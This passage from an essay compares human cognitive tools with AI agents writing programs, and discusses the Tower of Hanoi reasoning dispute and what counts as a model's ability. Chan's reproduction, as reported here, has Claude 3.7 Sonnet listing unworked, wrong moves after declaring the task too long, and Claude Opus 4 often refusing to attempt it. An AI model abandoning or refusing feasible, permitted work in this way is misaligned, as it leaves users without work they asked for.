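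Norman's most practical example is a prescription that a hospital gave to an 81-year-old man after a mild stroke. It listed six medicines with instructions such as "1 tablet 3 times a day". Such a list suits the doctor, who thinks about one medicine at a time, but the patient needs to know what to take at lunch. The psychologist Ruth Day rearranged it as a grid with a row for each medicine and a column for each time of day, and people interpreted the grid more accurately. An agent could write a program to turn the list into the grid, and could keep the list for the doctor and the grid for the patient.

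### What a representation leaves out

A representation is useful partly because it omits things. Norman imagines a man, Henri, explaining a car accident with objects on a table. Two pencils stand for cars, and a paper clip stands for a dog that ran into the road. A friend, Marie, moves a pencil to show how Henri could have steered around the dog. Henri objects that another car was in the way and adds a third pencil.

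Marie's reasoning was sound for the scene on the table, and Henri could correct it only because he had been there. The pencils also lack the weight and speed of real cars, so no one could use them to find out whether braking earlier would have helped. Norman warns that people leave things out mostly because they don't know how to represent them. They then tend to forget these things or give them little weight, even though they may be important.

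The keyword search for complaints has the same weakness. The program has no variable for a customer's tone, so tone can't affect the count, and nothing in the output shows that tone was left out. Missing data can be just as hard to notice. Norman redrew a map of radon, a radioactive gas, with darker shading for states where more homes had high levels. To illustrate the problem, he left the states without data white, which made them look as if they had almost no radon. A program that treats missing values as zeros has the same fault.

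### When people hand a task to a tool

Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define offloading as using physical action to change what a task requires so that it takes less mental work. Examples include setting a phone reminder and tilting your head to look at a rotated picture.

People are fairly sensible about what they offload. Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, asked people to learn pairs of words and let them save some on a computer. People saved the most difficult pairs. But the decision depends on their confidence in their own memory, and that confidence can be wrong.

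Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, measured how much a wrong belief matters. Participants dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in numerical order. Five of the 15 circles briefly appeared in a colour, and participants had to remember to drag these to the side of that colour later. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points per correct circle, or move each coloured circle next to its side straight away as a reminder and earn 2 to 9 points.

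If a person is right with probability *a* from memory and *r* with reminders, both methods earn the same number of points when a reminded circle is worth 10*a*/*r* points. In the first experiment, participants without training were right 65% of the time from memory and 97% with reminders, so the average break-even value was about 6.7 points, but they switched to reminders at 5.1. At 6 points, for example, they tended to choose reminders even though they would earn about 5.8 points per circle that way and 6.5 from memory.

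These participants had predicted that they would remember only 47% of the circles. If they had been right, the break-even value would have been about 4.9, close to where they switched. Underconfidence could therefore explain most of the average bias. However, individuals varied widely, and earlier research suggests that people also use reminders to avoid effort.

Another group made a prediction before each of five practice rounds and then saw their actual score. Their average bias was half as large, 0.8 points compared with 1.6. A second experiment, with 416 people, did not reproduce this reduction in average bias, but participants with the full training chose slightly closer to their own best strategy, with an average distance of 2.0 points compared with 2.4. Making predictions without seeing the scores didn't help, and the benefit of the full training seems real but small.

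An agent faces the same kind of choice between text and code, but GPT-4o made the opposite error on medium-length multiplications by using its tool too little. The experiments with people suggest that agents may also choose better after seeing how often their own attempts succeed, but can't show that they do.

Offloading also has drawbacks for people. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) found that it improved immediate performance but weakened later memory of the offloaded material, and Hutchins notes that skills may decline when a tool replaces them. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so running a program doesn't make it worse at arithmetic later, though further training that rewarded only program-writing might.

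After deciding to use a tool, people still have to decide whether to trust what it gives them. *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) tested this with lists people made themselves. In the first experiment, 72 students typed each list of about 20 spoken words into a file, counted backwards for 30 seconds with the file out of sight, and then used it to recall the words. The researchers secretly added a word to the fourth list while the students were counting.

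Every student wrote down the added word. This alone exaggerates their trust, because they lost nothing by copying a word, and 19 of them gave it a confidence of 0%. But when the word was in the middle of the list, average confidence in it was 79%, about the same as for genuine words in that position. Even after the researchers said they might have added a word, only 28% of this group could pick it out.

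In a second experiment, 40 students later took a test without the file. In 60% of cases, they said the added word had been on the list, compared with 66% for real words from that list and 2.5% for new ones. Making a list yourself evidently does little to protect you against later changes to it. An agent has an advantage if its original text is still in its context window, because it can compare the two versions.

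### People and agents compared

*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Artifacts* (Heersmink, 2013) distinguishes artifacts made by other people, such as maps and timetables, from those that users make for themselves, such as to-do lists and sketches. Users can't normally change a timetable, but they decide everything on a to-do list. A program that an agent writes is like the to-do list in this respect. Unlike a list, it also carries out a procedure, so a mistake in it can affect every result it produces.

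With pencil and paper, which Norman counts among the most important instruments, a patient person can do much of what a calculator does, but slowly. Squaring 2<sup>500</sup> to get 2<sup>1000</sup> would take about 32 hours at five seconds per single-digit product. An agent's slow method is to write out its reasoning in text. Both people and agents can also use the slow method to check the fast one, which may be why more numerate students were more likely to suspect the calculator that gave wrong answers.

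Some instruments, such as a telescope or a car's fuel gauge, give people information they couldn't get without them, however long they tried. Calculation alone doesn't do this for an agent, because the output can contain only what follows from the program and its inputs. A search engine or a camera is a closer counterpart to the telescope. The comparison between programs and human instruments therefore works best for calculators, tables and other tools that process information the user already has.

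Agents can make new tools with much less effort than people can. A tool is worth making if the effort it saves per use, multiplied by the number of uses, is greater than the effort of making it. The airline timetable that Norman discusses filled more than 1,500 large pages, and the publisher could justify the work only because many travellers used it. A person would rarely build a device to answer one question, but an agent can write a short program in seconds, so a single use may be enough.

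The program is also easier to inspect than most devices. A pocket calculator's user can test it on sums with known answers but can't see how it works, whereas an agent can read every line of its own code. The agent usually can't inspect the libraries the code uses as thoroughly, and it may read a faulty line, such as the one with `range(1, 100)`, without noticing the mistake.

People have had many generations to develop their instruments. Tables of data are thousands of years old, and Arabic numerals were once so unfamiliar that only highly educated people could use them. Hutchins describes how partial solutions to common problems are built into objects, knowledge and social arrangements, so later users don't have to find them again. Schools teach arithmetic, for instance, and airlines train pilots to use checklists.

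Agents inherit much of this. Python, its libraries and the published algorithms that models have learned are products of human work. But people have had only a few years to develop good practices for agents that use them, and some failures that look like limits of the models may come from this inexperience. For example, when scaffolding checked database counts for agents, it prevented most of their wrong answers.

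The comparison is most convincing as an argument against judging people or agents only by what they can do unaided. Heersmink observes that people often use artifacts for things the brain does badly or can't do, so there is little point in an artifact that copies what the brain already does well. An interpreter is similarly useful to a language model because it does things the model does badly or can't do. If an accountant's mental arithmetic is a poor guide to how well they can add up a company's costs with a calculator, an agent's unaided accuracy is a poor guide to how well it can add them up with an interpreter.

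The comparison is weakest on trust. A person with a calculator relies on the manufacturer's tests and on the experience of everyone who has used the same model. If each user independently has a 1% chance of noticing a certain fault, at least one of 1,000 users will almost certainly notice it. An agent that writes a new program for each task is the program's only user, so the chance that the fault is noticed is 1%. The agent is therefore responsible for the program's correctness as well as for using it properly.

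People are in the same position when they improvise. To compare three flights from San Diego to London, Norman invented a notation that adds 24 hours to any arrival time on the following day. One flight left at 21:00 and arrived at 20:30 the next day, which he wrote as 44:30. Subtracting the departure time gives 23 hours 30 minutes, and subtracting the seven-hour time difference leaves 16 hours 30 minutes.

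The time difference between the two cities is eight hours for most of the year. On a day when it was eight, each of Norman's durations would be an hour too long, though none would look wrong. The comparison between the three flights would still be correct, because the error is the same for each, but a traveller who used one of the durations to plan a dose of medicine would mistime it by an hour. People would soon complain about that mistake in a published timetable, but it can easily go unnoticed in a calculation that one person makes and uses once.

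Agents often improvise like this, but they can keep the programs they write. If an agent keeps a program, tests it on cases with known answers and reuses it, the program begins to build the kind of record that makes people trust a calculator. That record covers only the kinds of input the program has already handled, so a flight calculator that has worked all summer may still fail in the week when one country has changed its clocks and the other hasn't.

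## Whether writing the program counts as being able to do the task

Premise 4 is that anything an agent achieves with a program it wrote counts as something the agent can do. Whether this is true depends on what "can do" means, and people who disagree about it often have different abilities in mind.

| Sense | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided ability | What the model does by direct solving | What can the model itself carry out? |
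| Assisted ability | What the model and its tools do together | Will this system get the task done? |
| Tool-making ability | Making the tool that a task needs | Can the agent cope when nobody has supplied a tool? |

An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that can't program may still add long numbers if given a calculator. Another model may write a correct program but get no answer because the computer stops the program for running too long. Norman's outside observer, who watches a person and a calculator work together, sees only assisted ability.

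### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the others on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. A program can follow the same rule by calling itself:

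```
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

With 15 disks, these five lines print 32,767 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked the models to write out every move, allowed up to 64,000 tokens per response, and analysed 25 responses at each puzzle size. They counted a solution as correct if every move was legal and the stack ended up in the right place, even if it took more moves than necessary.

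Claude solved almost every puzzle with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at about eight disks and above, where the puzzle takes at least 255. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The models also wrote less reasoning near the size at which they began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

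*A knockout blow for LLMs*, an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in Communications of the ACM, puts Claude's accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi below 80% with seven disks and close to zero with eight. Ordinary slips can't fully explain such a sudden drop. If Claude had the same small chance of a slip at every move, 80% accuracy over the 127 moves for seven disks would imply about 64% over the 255 moves for eight.

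A comment posted within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), argued instead that the models could solve the puzzle but cut long answers short. Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a Lua function that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, listing every move would have taken about 328,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit.

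The test was preliminary. Lawsen gave no exact scores or number of trials, and explained in a footnote that the budget was too small for a proper statistical sample. The token limit also can't explain the failures at eight disks, because 255 moves need only about 2,550 tokens. Marcus made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop early.

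Lawsen later disowned the comment, most of which Claude Opus had written. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Lawsen called it a joke filled with errors. In Lawsen's account, quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, the comment was intended as "obvious satire", but Lawsen "realised I'd messed up" after hearing from a researcher who regularly reviewed serious submissions of about the same quality.

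Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found better support for the comment's main observation when he reproduced part of the Apple experiment for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed wrong moves without working them out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to try. This would explain why the models reasoned less on larger puzzles, but not why they failed at eight disks. Chan also says that these models can easily write the program, but he gives no success rate.

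Lawsen and Chan both found a clear mistake in another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river. Some of the larger cases had no solution, and Shojaee and colleagues had scored them as failures by the models.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether long answers were the problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The researchers ran ten trials at each size from three disks to ten. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. On the river puzzle, the model reliably solved a case with 100 pairs once the researchers left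 out the impossible cases.

Newer experiments also find that models struggle to carry out long procedures. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test in which models received a simple rule for choosing which disk to move at each step of the Tower of Hanoi. The rule is to write the move's number in binary and find the last 1, whose position from the right gives the disk's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The models didn't have to plan anything, but their accuracy still collapsed on long lists. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports sharp drops in accuracy across nine kinds of puzzle for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

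### A million moves without a program

Models can complete very long solutions if other software organises the work. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and a language model chose every one. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and gave it no tools. The system works as follows:

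1. The software sends the model the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and asks for one move and the position that results.
2. It discards responses that are too long or in the wrong format, because these are more likely to contain mistakes.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other answer.
4. It sends the winning position to the model as the start of the next step.

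If each vote is right with probability *p*, and the wrong votes all go to a single alternative, an answer that needs a lead of *k* votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

Suppose the model errs once in a thousand responses, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed for short ones. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the system gets about one step in a billion wrong and has a 99.9% chance of completing all the moves. Without voting, it would have practically no chance. The method requires more than three million calls to the model, whereas a program needs none.

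As in Checkers Jumping, a few steps were much harder than the rest. Voting still gave the right answer on these steps, although one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding suspicious responses reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so their experiment tested only whether the model could execute it. Lawsen asked the models to write the strategy as code and leave the execution to a computer.

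| Test | What the model had to produce | Ability tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | The whole list of moves | Unaided |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | A few moves at a time | Mostly unaided, with software dividing up the work |
| Meyerson and colleagues | One move at a time, using a given strategy | Assisted, without a program for the moves |
| Lawsen | A program that prints the moves | Tool-making |

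These results are compatible. In mid-2025, the same model could fail to list 255 moves and still write a program that lists 32,767. Marcus and Chan disagree mainly about which result matters. Marcus wants to know what models can do without help, while Chan asks why anyone should judge the model apart from the interpreter that products such as ChatGPT already include. Chan adds that people would also write a script instead of listing 1,023 moves by hand.

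### Recalling a program and devising one

A model that writes the program for the Tower of Hanoi may be remembering it, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise with many published solutions. Marcus compares this to a mathematics exam that requires students to integrate by hand. Software could give the answer, but the teacher wants to know whether the students understand the method. On this view, a model that retrieves code without understanding it will do worse when the problem is new or conditions change.

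A modified puzzle could test this. Suppose that each disk has one forbidden move, chosen at random. If there are two disks and the large one can't go directly from peg A to peg C, the solution takes five moves instead of three:

1. Move the small disk from A to C.
2. Move the large disk from A to B.
3. Move the small disk from C to A.
4. Move the large disk from B to C.
5. Move the small disk from A to C.

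The standard Tower of Hanoi program breaks the new rule on its second move. A correct program needs an extra case for disks that must go through the third peg. With 15 disks, the solution still takes at least 32,767 moves, and a simulator can check every one. Reciting the standard program would fail, but an agent that understood why it works could adapt it.

The agent might also solve the modified puzzle with breadth-first search, a standard method that examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. Fifteen disks have 3<sup>15</sup>, or about 14 million, possible positions, which a computer can search easily. The agent would also be recalling this method, but it would have to turn the new rules into code correctly, and the method works on many other puzzles. A human programmer who did the same would clearly have solved the problem. Recall is therefore a serious objection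 only when the model remembers a solution to the specific task used to test it.

To exclude that kind of recall, an experimenter should invent the rules after the model's training has ended, vary them at random, and give no hint about the method. The task should also be too long to do reliably in text and have answers that software can check. The Boolean circuit task comes fairly close, because Koplow and colleagues generated its rules at random.

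In 2026, an internal Anthropic model proved that two well-known computing problems have faster algorithms than many researchers had thought possible. The problems are finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. The model couldn't have copied these algorithms, because nobody had found them. It did use an approach that researchers had already tried without success, so the result combined existing ideas with something new. In mid-2025, Marcus wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that models are great on familiar problems and suspect on anything else, which is now too pessimistic.

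### Otto's notebook

Philosophers were debating where a thinker ends and a tool begins long before they considered language models. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps useful information in a notebook. When Otto wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it.

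Clark and Chalmers rely on what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, we should count it as part of the person's thinking. They don't apply this to every object within reach. Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down.

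The parity principle seems to support premise 4. If a model listed all 32,767 moves in its own text, everyone would agree that it had solved the puzzle. An interpreter that works out the same moves is doing the same job, so its work should count too. But the same reasoning would apply to a program that a person had written for the agent, so it supports a claim about assisted ability, not one about tool-making ability.

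A throwaway program also differs from Otto's notebook because the agent may use it once and delete it, whereas Otto relies on his notebook every day. A collection of tested programs that an agent keeps and reuses is a closer match. Trust is another difference. Otto's automatic trust in his notebook helps make it part of his mind, but an agent that trusted every program in the same way would accept the programs' silent errors.

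Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) and later work that connecting a tool to a thinker doesn't make the tool part of the thinker. They joke that a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that human thinking involves distinctive kinds of processes. For example, people tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and a notebook shows no such pattern.

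An interpreter doesn't make the model's slips, so it clearly works differently from the model. By Adams and Aizawa's standard, the feature that makes premise 2 true is therefore a reason not to count the interpreter as part of the model's thinking.

However, it is hard to say what is inside a language model and what is outside it. Software stores the model's chain of thought and feeds it back to the model, much as Otto rereads his notebook. Anyone who counts only what happens in the model's parameters would also have to treat chain of thought as a tool. Counting it as unaided work is partly a convention, but a useful one, because the model has to produce every step.

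Premise 4 can be true even if Adams and Aizawa are right. We can say that an accountant is able to prepare a company's accounts with a spreadsheet without thinking that the spreadsheet is part of the accountant's mind. But their objection does rule out drawing a conclusion about the model from the success of the whole system. If a program solves the puzzle with 15 disks, we still don't know how well the model can keep track of disks in text.

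### Scripts and general-purpose tools

AI researchers had a similar argument about scaffolding in the comments on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post by eggsyntax (2024) about whether language models can reason in general.

One commenter compared a heavily scaffolded model to the Egyptian army in its 1973 war with Israel. Egyptian planners had scripted unit movements in detail and drilled the troops exhaustively, so officers in the field had few difficult decisions to make. In this admittedly simplified account, the army fought as if it had a highly competent officer corps until the script ran out, then became increasingly vulnerable to Israeli counterattacks.

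The commenter worried that people who write scaffolding may be doing the hardest part of the task themselves. Suppose a model can write code but can't debug it. Its developers could break the work into easy pieces, have the model try each piece many times, and pass the remaining failures to human programmers. The model still couldn't debug, even though the system might be worth a lot of money.

Another commenter replied that this applies mainly to scaffolding built for a narrow task. The commenter counted eyes as scaffolding too, because they help with many mental tasks, just as a text editor helps with many kinds of work. On this view, needing a general-purpose tool is no more a sign of incompetence than needing to see. eggsyntax agreed that success with task-specific scaffolding would be poor evidence of general reasoning, but had meant general-purpose scaffolding.

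An interpreter is a general-purpose tool, while a program for the Tower of Hanoi is closer to a script. Unlike in the Egyptian case, an agent can write the script itself. If it can also write a new one when the task changes, it has the ability that the army's officers lacked in the commenter's account. It lacks that ability if it has to wait for its developers to write the next script.

Meyerson and colleagues' system depends on its developers in this way. Its voting method could work on other tasks, but people would have to supply a new strategy and decide what counts as a step. An experimenter could measure this dependence by giving a system a series of unrelated tasks without letting anyone change its scaffolding between them. The commenter who mentioned eyes suggested a similar test, with tasks drawn at random from the full range of human mental work.

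### Choosing the right sense of ability

Forecasters should usually consider assisted ability, because people will use models with whatever tools are available. In 2025, someone who looked only at the lists of moves would have predicted that the models couldn't solve the puzzle with 15 disks, but anyone with an interpreter could have used them to get the solution in seconds. *General Reasoning in LLMs*, an introduction to eggsyntax's post and related ones, argues that an inability to reason in certain ways will delay dangerous AI only if neither larger models nor scaffolding can overcome it.

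Tool-making ability also matters when forecasting how a system will do on unfamiliar tasks. If developers spent months on the scaffolding behind a good result, that result is weak evidence of how the system will do next week on a task that nobody prepared it for.

Anyone measuring ability needs to say which kind. Measuring unaided ability is reasonable for Marcus's purpose, just as a teacher may ban calculators from an exam. An experimenter measuring assisted ability has to report the tools, the time limit and any human help, and keep these the same when comparing models. In a test of tool-making ability, the agent has to start without a ready-made program or a description of the method.

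In the Hanoi dispute, Shojaee and colleagues tested only lists of moves, and Lawsen tested only programs, without reporting how many were correct. The dispute would have been much easier to settle if someone had asked the same models for both on the same puzzles and counted the correct solutions.

Explaining why a model fails has to start from its unaided ability, but giving it different kinds of help can reveal the cause. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses models that can answer questions about what other people believe but don't use this knowledge when they act. The model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unless prompted, or may represent the beliefs internally without connecting them to its choices. If it succeeds when a prompt asks about the beliefs directly, it probably already had the ability. To find out whether the representations affect its choices, researchers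 would have to alter them while the model is acting and see whether its behavior changes.

A correct program for the Tower of Hanoi shows that a model can produce the procedure, whether from memory or by working it out. If the model then lists the moves incorrectly, it may be unable to carry out the procedure, or it may have given up because the list was too long. Meyerson and colleagues separated these explanations by asking for one move at a time, so the model had no long list to avoid. The remaining errors, roughly one in a thousand moves, were mistakes in carrying out a single step.
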